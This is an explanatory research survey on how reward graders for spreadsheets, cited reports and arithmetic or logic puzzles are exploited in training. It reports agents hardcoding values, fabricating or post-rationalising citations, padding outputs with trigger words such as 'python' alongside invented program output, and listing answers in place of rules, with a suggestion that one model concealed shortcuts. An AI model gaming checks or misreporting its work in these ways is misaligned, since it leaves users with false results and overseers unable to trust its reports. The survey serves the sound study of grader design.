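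SpreadsheetBench has three similar versions of each task, each with a different workbook. If a model writes a program with the first workbook's answer typed into it, the program will fail on the other two, but this check works only if the same program is run on all three. Chi and colleagues' logs contain 2,726 attempts, nearly three per task, so their agent apparently handled each workbook separately and could have typed in a different answer each time. Of their 5,928 training tasks, 2,417 start with more than one workbook, but each task has a single reference result, so the extra workbooks may be additional inputs rather than alternative versions.

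A spreadsheet can show the right numbers and still not work as intended. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build complete financial models, which managers use to try out different assumptions. If someone changes a growth rate from 5% to 3%, the results should change too, but they won't if they were typed in instead of calculated by formulas. In one task, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web agent filled the output columns with correct numbers that it had computed elsewhere. In another, its formula added up the wrong range of quarters, but the quarterly figures were so close that the result happened to be right. Comparing values would have missed both faults, but Yen and colleagues caught them with a language-model judge that could inspect the formulas.

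A simple rule could require each result cell to contain a formula, but a cell containing "=1800" would pass. For a better check, a program could change one assumption, recalculate the workbook and check that the results change to the correct values. That applies the idea of several workbook versions to the finished file.

Training on one kind of check can also teach habits that another kind penalises. Under Ye and colleagues' spreadsheet rules, the model had to write computed values instead of formulas, probably because a formula written by a script has no stored result for the grader to read. After training, the model followed this rule in 19 of 21 test cases where it had not done so unaided. This habit suited the benchmark but would fail the formula criteria in MBABench.

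Other checks in their project protect existing data. Many SpreadsheetBench tasks include a few completed cells in the answer area as examples, and models often overwrite them. Ye and colleagues' program compares these cells before and after the edit and rejects it if any have changed. After training, the model left these cells alone in 24 of 26 cases. However, the program checks only the answer area and skips cells that contain formulas.

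*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improved a spreadsheet agent and a language-model grader together. In each round, a third agent could revise the instructions of one of them. All three ran on the same model. Under its final instructions, the grader relies mainly on comparing the output with the input cell by cell, partly to find lost rows and unrequested changes. The spreadsheet agent's success rate rose from 72.6% to 84.7%. But the grader agreed with the benchmark about which of two outputs was better 71.9% of the time at the start and 72.8% at the end, a difference within the variation between runs.

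Gao and colleagues suggest that the test pairs contained only obvious differences, which the original grader could already recognise. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of the credit was still missing. The benchmark checks only certain cells, so the grader may sometimes have correctly marked down damage elsewhere. It may also have detected every change but been unable to determine whether the changes were correct.

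In Scale AI's data-cleaning task, an agent had to turn a messy dataset into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. It could score well by copying reference values, and the grader made this problem worse by giving credit for the same copied figure in all three. Shi and colleagues merged the repeated criteria and separated formatting from correctness. They also had the grader recompute the results from the submitted work, and kept the reference only as a secondary check.

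Recomputing a report's figures from its spreadsheet catches figures that don't match, but not data missing from the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet has only three of the 12 contracts and the report adds those up correctly, the figures agree. The grader still has to check the original file to find the other nine.

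## How can a text full of citations be unsupported by its sources?

A spreadsheet grader can compare cells, but a citation grader has to decide whether one text supports another. Suppose a model writes a research brief on road safety, and one of its sources is a city study with this passage:

> In March 2023 the city lowered the speed limit on the ring road. Injuries there fell from 40 to 31 over the next year. Traffic also fell, so the limit may not be the cause.

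A grader can ask five questions about a citation. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive, each with an output that passes.

| Question | An output that passes | Why it fails the next question |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a citation marker? | "Injuries fell after the city lowered the limit," citing "Marsh 2021" | Marsh 2021 does not exist |
| Does the source exist? | "Injuries rose after the city lowered the limit," citing the city study | The sentence reverses the finding |
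| Does the passage support the sentence? | "Injuries fell after the city lowered the limit," citing a campaign leaflet that repeats the figures | The leaflet gives no origin for the figures |
| Is the source good enough? | The same sentence, written from memory, with the city study added afterwards | The model did not rely on the study |
| Did the writer rely on it? | The same sentence, written from the city study | – |

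A text search can find a citation marker, and a catalogue lookup can find the source. A person or a model has to read the cited passage to judge whether it supports the claim. Judging the source's quality usually requires knowledge of the field, and finding out whether the model that wrote the text relied on the source requires an experiment on that model.

### Markers and real sources

collab-eval's rules check only the easiest of these questions, whether the text has citation markers. Its featured example of a citation failure is a fluent, well-argued brief with no markers, which the marker check catches. In a companion test, the brief has markers and its marker score is high, but the rules don't assess accuracy or overstated claims.

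Another probe keeps the citations but reverses the argument, and it still passes the rules. iris-axon-lab also lists source diversity as a blind spot, because a brief that cites one source for everything can have as many citation markers as one that cites ten. A program could count distinct sources, but a model could then spread the same unsupported claims across ten of them.

Counting citation markers can also favor models that invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 versions of openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7% for versions trained further as assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained versions but not in the base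 models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points.

Naboulsi then built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations and never checked whether the sources existed. It scored the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that this is unproven. The models may have been following the instruction to cite, and the study did not vary the reward during training. The judge that looked up the sources failed to find some real ones, so some of the fabrication rates are too high.

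Restricting what a model can cite can prevent it from inventing references. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the research paper that belongs at a given point in a text, and the model can only choose a paper it has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar catalogue. The reward depends on finding the paper the original author cited, so an equally good alternative would presumably count as wrong.

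A citation can lead to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations from three models' answers to open biomedical questions. All of them led to real papers or records. A language-model judge found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

### Measuring support: citation recall and precision

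*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automatically measures how well citations support a text. It treats each sentence as a statement and gives two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a supported statement.

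Let *C* be the set of passages cited for a statement *s*, and let *φ*(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the passages *P* together imply *s*, and 0 otherwise. The statement has a recall of 1 if

$$C \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C, s) = 1$$

A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support it without *c*:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

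A citation has a precision of 1 if the statement it is attached to has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Suppose A is the city study, B is a page showing that injuries fell on Mill Street, and C1 is a page about parking fees.

| Statement | Cited | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries on the ring road fell from 40 to 31. | A, C1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Injuries fell on the ring road and on Mill Street. | A, B | 1 | 2 of 2 |
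| Injuries on the ring road rose. | A | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Residents like the new limit. | none | 0 | – |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Neither A nor B fully supports the Mill Street statement on its own, but both count because removing either would leave it without full support.

ALCE computes *φ* with an entailment model, a neural network trained to decide whether one text implies another. The model returns 1 if the cited passages imply the statement and 0 if they don't. It agreed with human raters on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Its main weakness is in handling partial support. If one source covers half of a statement and two others together cover all of it, ALCE marks the first source irrelevant, although a reader may find it useful. The raters disagreed with ALCE on about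 a third of the citations it marked irrelevant.

ALCE also gives the same zero to a statement that contradicts its source and to one that its source never mentions. Newer graders use a language model to give a more detailed verdict. In *CompareDR* (2026), the judge can find a claim supported, partly supported or contradicted, or report that it has too little material to decide or that there is no citation. "The new limit prevented nine injuries" would probably count as partly supported, because the city study reports nine fewer injuries but doesn't attribute them to the limit. The judge assesses whether the claim is true separately, and may not use other sources to make up for a bad citation. Kaliutau's experiment with reworded passages showed that a judge of this kind can still miss a change from "some" to "all".

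Even a perfect check of each sentence would miss what the brief leaves out. A brief could accurately report the fall in injuries and never mention that traffic fell too. The sources would fully support every sentence, but the reader would still conclude that the limit had worked.

### Copying the source

The easiest way to write a sentence that a source supports is to copy one from the source. Gao and colleagues tested this shortcut on questions that have several correct answers. They compared ChatGPT's responses with two copied texts, each cited as its own source: the top search result, which was a passage of about 100 words, and the first two sentences of that passage.

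| Response | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Top search result | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| Its first two sentences | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Correctness here is the share of expected answers that appear in the text. The two copied sentences scored higher than ChatGPT on citations and the same on fluency, so only the correctness score showed that they left out most of the answers. Computing that score requires a list of expected answers, which a grader won't have for most research briefs.

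An early audit suggests that commercial products had a similar problem. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people check answers collected from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. Each system received 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

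The systems with more precise citations seemed less helpful. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, and the lowest helpfulness rating, 4.34 out of 5, while YouChat had the lowest precision, 63.6%, and the highest rating, 4.62. The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on only four systems, whose ratings differ by less than 0.3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying is the cause, and the systems whose wording was closest to their sources did tend to have higher precision. When they asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, with accurate citations that didn't address the question. The raters judged helpfulness before they checked any citations, so YouChat's high rating may also show how convincing an unsupported answer can be.

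### Current research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cited facts that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

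More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%, so a grader that checked only those two things would have missed the decline.

Onweller and colleagues think the agents had too much information to combine. The researchers' method may account for some of the drop. Their program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the writer may not have meant it to cover. The judge also fails any fact it is uncertain about.

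Other benchmarks give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The results depend on the tasks, which sentences a grader assigns to a citation, and how it treats partial support. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

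Errors can also enter when one agent passes its findings to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through multi-agent systems. In the two systems with stronger models, faulty citation was the main problem at the orchestrator (the agent that coordinates the others), while the other agents mostly invented claims. In the system with a smaller model, agents invented claims at every stage.

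### Is the source good enough?

Support checks treat a campaign leaflet and an official study alike if both contain the same figures. A program could require recent publications, sources from an approved list or at least five different websites, but five websites can all repeat one press release, and the right source depends on the claim. For example, the leaflet is poor evidence about injuries but probably the best evidence of what the campaigners want.

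A grader can do better if someone specifies the necessary evidence in advance. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) worked with medical experts on 47 questions about gene variants that cause disease. One score measures whether the cited text fully supports the claims, and another measures whether the answer includes the type of evidence the question asks for. An answer can therefore lose marks for citing the wrong kind of evidence, even if that evidence supports its claims. However, each new set of questions requires experts' time.

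### Training with citation rewards

In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter research agent of the same name. Most of its reward came from a language-model judge applying a list of criteria, with smaller rewards for formatting, searching and citations. One exploit they describe is copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, as in ALCE's shortcut test.

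They addressed this by changing the criteria during training, which requires another language model to keep writing new ones and a judge to apply them. The model compares the agent's attempts and adds criteria, including negative ones that deduct points for habits such as copying. In a comparison, leaving out the changing criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points.

The citation reward seems to have mattered little. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, used the citation reward in only one of them, and got comparable results from both. In their main run, they used the reward only for the first 650 steps.

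A reward for covering every claim encourages the opposite fault, citing everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking". Its reward includes a score for whether the cited documents contain all the steps needed to reach the answer, and a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) take the simpler precaution of reading no more than 20 cited pages per answer. A model could still cite 20 pages where three would do. Their judge also pools the text of all the cited pages, so a claim can pass even if the marker beside it points to the wrong page.

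Zhang and colleagues trained agents on questions that require several linked facts. A question might ask for a novelist whose teacher founded a school in 1950. The agent has to name both the novelist and the teacher, and cite pages that support each fact. When these were the only requirements, agents learned to collect facts unrelated to their answer. An agent could name anyone who founded a school in 1950 and cite a genuine page about that person. The researchers therefore added a connection check, which counts a fact only if other supported facts link it to the final answer. The agent now earns credit for naming the school's founder only if a cited page shows that this person taught the novelist.

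They also limited how much citations could earn. The reward *R* is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,o\,c$$

where *o* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the share of facts that pass all the checks, scaled so that the best attempt in the group gets 1, and *α* is the weight on citations. With *α* at 0.3, a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent supports it, and a correct one earns between 0.7 and 1. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller agent, with 4 billion parameters, on two of the four benchmarks.

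| Training reward | BrowseComp (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 14.7 | 41.1 |
| Full method, *α* = 0.3 | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| Full method, *α* = 0.5 | 17.0 | 42.4 |
| *α* = 0.3, no connection check | 15.1 | 44.0 |
| *α* = 0.3, wrong answers can also earn citation credit | 13.3 | 40.8 |

Giving citation credit to wrong answers was worse than having no citation reward. Early in training, when few attempts are correct, a wrong answer with good citations can score above its group's average, so the algorithm reinforces it.

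Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of about ten facts per question were supported by the pages that the larger agent, with 30 billion parameters, cited. Training on the final answer alone, which ignores citations, lowered the number from 6.2 to 5.3, while the full method raised it to 6.6. The method depends on questions built from known chains of facts, so it doesn't transfer directly to an open-ended research brief. It also needs a judge that can read the cited pages. A manual review of 164 of the judge's decisions about these facts found that 95.1% were correct.

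### Correct citations that the model did not use

None of these rewards shows whether the model took its claim from the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model had also retrieved the document and its content influenced the statement. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a matching document, they call the citation post-rationalised.

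A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to check one sentence. But whether the model relied on the source or on its memory matters when the two disagree. If the city corrects its injury figures, a model that relies on memory may repeat the old ones and cite the corrected study.

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, questions with five documents each. They then added short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to other documents without any context and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often matched words instead of using the content. But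 the test covered one model from 2024, and the model might have cited some of the relevant documents anyway.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to train agents directly to rely on their search results. The researchers had found that agents rewarded for correct formatting and correct answers could learn to call search tools without using the results, or to call the same tool over and over. In their method, the agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite their identifiers. A rule checks that the identifiers exist and that the agent cited results only if it said they were helpful.

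The agent could satisfy that rule by citing at random, so the researchers added a test that changes the evidence. If the agent answered "yes", they replace the cited text with text on another topic and measure how far the probability of "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6. If the agent answered "no", they insert a relevant-looking passage written by a language model and reward a rise in the probability of "yes". A separate judge scores whether the cited evidence supports the final answer.

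The trained agent scored 78.0 on 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several facts, compared with 67.4 for an agent with the same tools and an ordinary reward. The test requires running the model again on the altered text. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues changed the evidence at one step per attempt. Changing it at two steps made training more stable and improved the final results, but took more computation.

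The inserted passages need not be true, so the test can reward an agent for rating a plausible but made-up passage as helpful. The test also measures only the agent's judgement of the search results, not whether its answer changes with the evidence. An agent could therefore learn to recognise off-topic text and still answer from memory.

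## Why does training find the gap between a check and its purpose?

Revised reports, cleaned spreadsheets and cited briefs fail in the same way. The grader measures only some of the qualities that matter, so an output can score well while lacking the others.

| Task | What the rules check | What they leave out | An output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document revision | Length and active voice | Whether the source supports the claims | A short, active text with an invented claim |
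| Spreadsheet cleaning | Format and row count | Whether every original row is there | Three clean rows, four times each |
| Citation grounding | Citation markers | Whether the source supports the sentence | A reversed argument with its citations intact |

Training finds the outputs in the last column largely because they are often easier to produce than good work. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at cleaning a table of 12 contracts. Two are correct, 10 reach the right row count by repeating clean rows, and 88 fail. All 12 passes get the same advantage, so the update reinforces repeated rows five times as often as correct cleaning. Both become more common, but repeated rows remain the more common of the two. Once nearly every attempt passes, most groups contain no failures to learn from, and correct tables have never earned more reward than those with repeated rows.

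### Rewarding the format alone

A small open experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, shows how fast this can happen. The model was prompted to solve school mathematics problems step by step and put its final answer inside a pair of tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded only the answer, and a third rewarded both, with a weight of 0.3 for the tags and 0.7 for the answer. The table shows the share of outputs with proper tags and the share with a correct answer, before and after 100 training steps.

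| Reward | Proper tags | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the tags-only reward, accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20, even though nothing in that reward penalised correct answers. One plausible reason is that the experiment cut every output off at 512 tokens. An attempt with long working could end before it reached the tags, while a bare number in tags always scored. The answer-only run lost its tags in much the same way.

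Each reward was used in only one training run, on 100 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The collapse in accuracy is probably too large to be due to chance.

### How strict would a safe reward have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which captures the whole intent, with a proxy, which is what training increases. A policy *π* is a way of behaving. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. Let *J*(*π*) be the average reward that a policy earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π′* such that

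$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from *π′* to *π* raises the score and makes the work worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. One proxy counts only the attic, and another counts the attic and the bedroom.

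| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks these two plans in the wrong order. The attic-and-bedroom proxy scores them equally, which the definition allows, and it never reverses the order of any two fixed plans. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. A word counter fails this test badly because it leaves out truth, which alone matters more than length.

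Even the better proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day and scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the kitchen every day and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. On average, the second robot scores 1.5 on the true reward but only 0.5 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though it does better.

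Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is possible, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This holds even among policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy. Language models are random policies because they sample their outputs. Any grader that gives a model something to learn, and ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward, is therefore hackable.

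A hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues define a reward as hackable if a bad path exists, however unlikely training is to take it. Their definition also covers cases where the proxy undervalues some very beneficial behavior that training would never come across, and they give the example of a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. They call the definition "arguably too strict".

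*Correlated Proxies* (2024) agrees, and proposes comparing the result of training with a starting point. The proxy must first be a reasonable target, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the untrained model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the remaining condition for such a proxy to be hackable:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

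Here *π*\* is the policy that does best on the proxy and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy. This condition matches the common complaint that training made the model worse, so a model that improves less than it could have does not meet it.

### What happens when qualities compete

The strict definition shows that a reward can go wrong but not why the omitted qualities should get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain this with limited resources. In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content and cares about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value *U* is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space restrict the total:

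$$U = a + b + c + d, \qquad a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \le 100$$

Because of the squares, each further gain in one quality requires giving up more of the others. The company measures only revenue and engagement. The table lists four states that use up the whole budget, in the order an optimiser might pass through them.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
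| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, both numbers rise, because the system has neglected revenue and engagement, and improving them adds more true value than it takes away. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. In the last row, the proxy rises by about 0.1 and the true value falls by nearly 2. A developer who sees only the proxy column can't tell when the true value starts to fall.

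In this example, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result without this limit. If an omitted quality can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than any level they choose. This holds whichever qualities the proxy includes and whatever method the optimiser uses.

The theorem assumes that more of every quality is better and that a limit forces trade-offs among them. It also assumes that pushing any quality far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Finally, it assumes that the optimiser pushes the proxy to its maximum, or increases it without limit if it has no maximum, while nobody changes the objective.

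The theorem applies well to a word limit. If a response must contain 40 keywords in at most 300 words, each keyword leaves less room for the answer. But a true sentence is often no longer than a false one, and a model can use the active voice without inventing anything. Where qualities don't compete, the theorem gives no reason to expect the omitted one to fall. Training also usually stops well short of the maximum.

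Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to require the system to leave every unmeasured quality exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. A rule that the notes column of a spreadsheet must stay unchanged does this for one column, but such rules protect only what someone has thought to include. The second is for a person to revise the objective as the situation changes, so that it always measures the qualities that matter most then. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser moves slowly between revisions and never destroys anything without gaining something in return. If the optimiser might waste resources freely, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

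### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

Neither theory predicts how a particular language model will respond to a particular flaw. To find out, researchers need a task where they know every correct answer and can introduce the flaws themselves. The ETH Zurich study *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each.

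Earlier studies mostly modelled grader errors as random flips, and several found that these only slow training. A real rule makes the same mistake on every output of the same kind, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Egashira and colleagues therefore compared random errors with systematic ones. Some of their graders rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. Others accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, or any output containing a certain word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

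| Grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

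Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13 points short after training with random rejections. A model can get around a systematic false rejection by writing its correct answers differently. In an extreme test, the grader rejected everything in English, which at the start included nearly every correct answer, yet both models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language-detection software.

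Graders that consistently accepted the same kinds of wrong answer did lasting damage. The grader that allowed a 10% error was soon accepting almost every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get within that margin. With nearly all attempts passing, the models had little left to learn from and stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. This would not count as reward hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, because the models ended up far better than they began. The "python" runs would meet that standard, because the grader accepted every correct answer, so its score correlated with the true reward at the start, and the models ended up far worse than they began.

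### Why one word was worse than another

A model could satisfy either word rule by adding the word to an otherwise normal answer. With "Certainly", the models did roughly that. Their outputs began "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and went on to mostly correct working. The "python" rule instead led models to write something like a Python program, followed by a block of output they had made up without running it. For the sum above, the made-up output gave −33.05, while the correct result is 79.637.

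Training reinforces everything in an output that passes, so a trigger's effect depends on what usually accompanies it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that an error-free grader would have assigned to output *y*. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than average.

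They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Outputs with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share correct | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct sums |
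| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt over and over |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve sums without the phrase |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. Repeating the prompt was common enough at the start for training to pick it up. Outputs with "let me verify" were rarer and usually did worse than the correct answers around them, so the phrase faded before the model could exploit it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen is an even clearer case, because it never wrote "python" during training and so the flaw did it no harm.

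These results make it hard to judge a grader by its error rate before training. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of the grader that accepts near misses, so that it accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. The halved range produced strictly fewer errors on the untrained model's outputs, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a two-sided range keeps the correct answer in the middle, whereas a one-sided range pushes the model away from it.

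The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. It was less stable in the instruction-tuned Qwen, where most of the near-miss graders led to a collapse rather than a plateau. Using an error-free grader on one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

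All of this comes from one arithmetic task, with flaws that are cruder than most real ones. Few developers would use a grader that accepts every output containing the word "python". A collapse like that would also be easy to notice, since the outputs are absurd.

### Errors that came with the tests

A more natural flaw can do much less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems. Each task comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang rewarded one group of models for passing these tests and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

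The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 outputs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% had bugs. Yet on new problems, the two groups of models finished only 0.2 points apart, and Zhang could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points. The share of accepted errors didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Two other model families showed a similarly small effect on new problems.

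The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic study because the flaw there applies more widely. A model that learns to write "python" passes on every problem, so each success strengthens a habit that works on the rest, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests for one task is useless for the next. Document graders look closer to the arithmetic case, because repeating rows or adding citation markers works on almost any input. But Zhang's models had no more than 1.5 billion parameters and trained only briefly, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

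### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Much stronger models have also found a shortcut that works everywhere. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader applies the rule to the trains and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one.

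A model can pass by listing the answers (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on) instead of finding a rule. A grader that checks only the directions accepts both this list and a real explanation.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues create an equivalent puzzle by renaming every train and car and leaving the colors, lengths and other properties unchanged. They then test the model's original output on the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An output that passes the original puzzle and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

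The table covers the hardest 250 puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if the rule also works after the renaming.

| Model | Solved (%) | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 0 |

Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and became common where real solutions were hard to find. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini solved more puzzles but also took more shortcuts. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that, as far as they know, had no RLVR training. That comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. The third, OLMo-3.1, did take shortcuts and had a longer period of RLVR.

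Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones. In the first copy, the scores on both sets of puzzles rose together until around step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

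Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like rules but named specific cars, so they were the same list in a different form. Helff and colleagues suspect that training had encouraged the model to conceal what it was doing. Their test can't show that, and a plain list would have passed the same check. The model may just have written rules out of habit.

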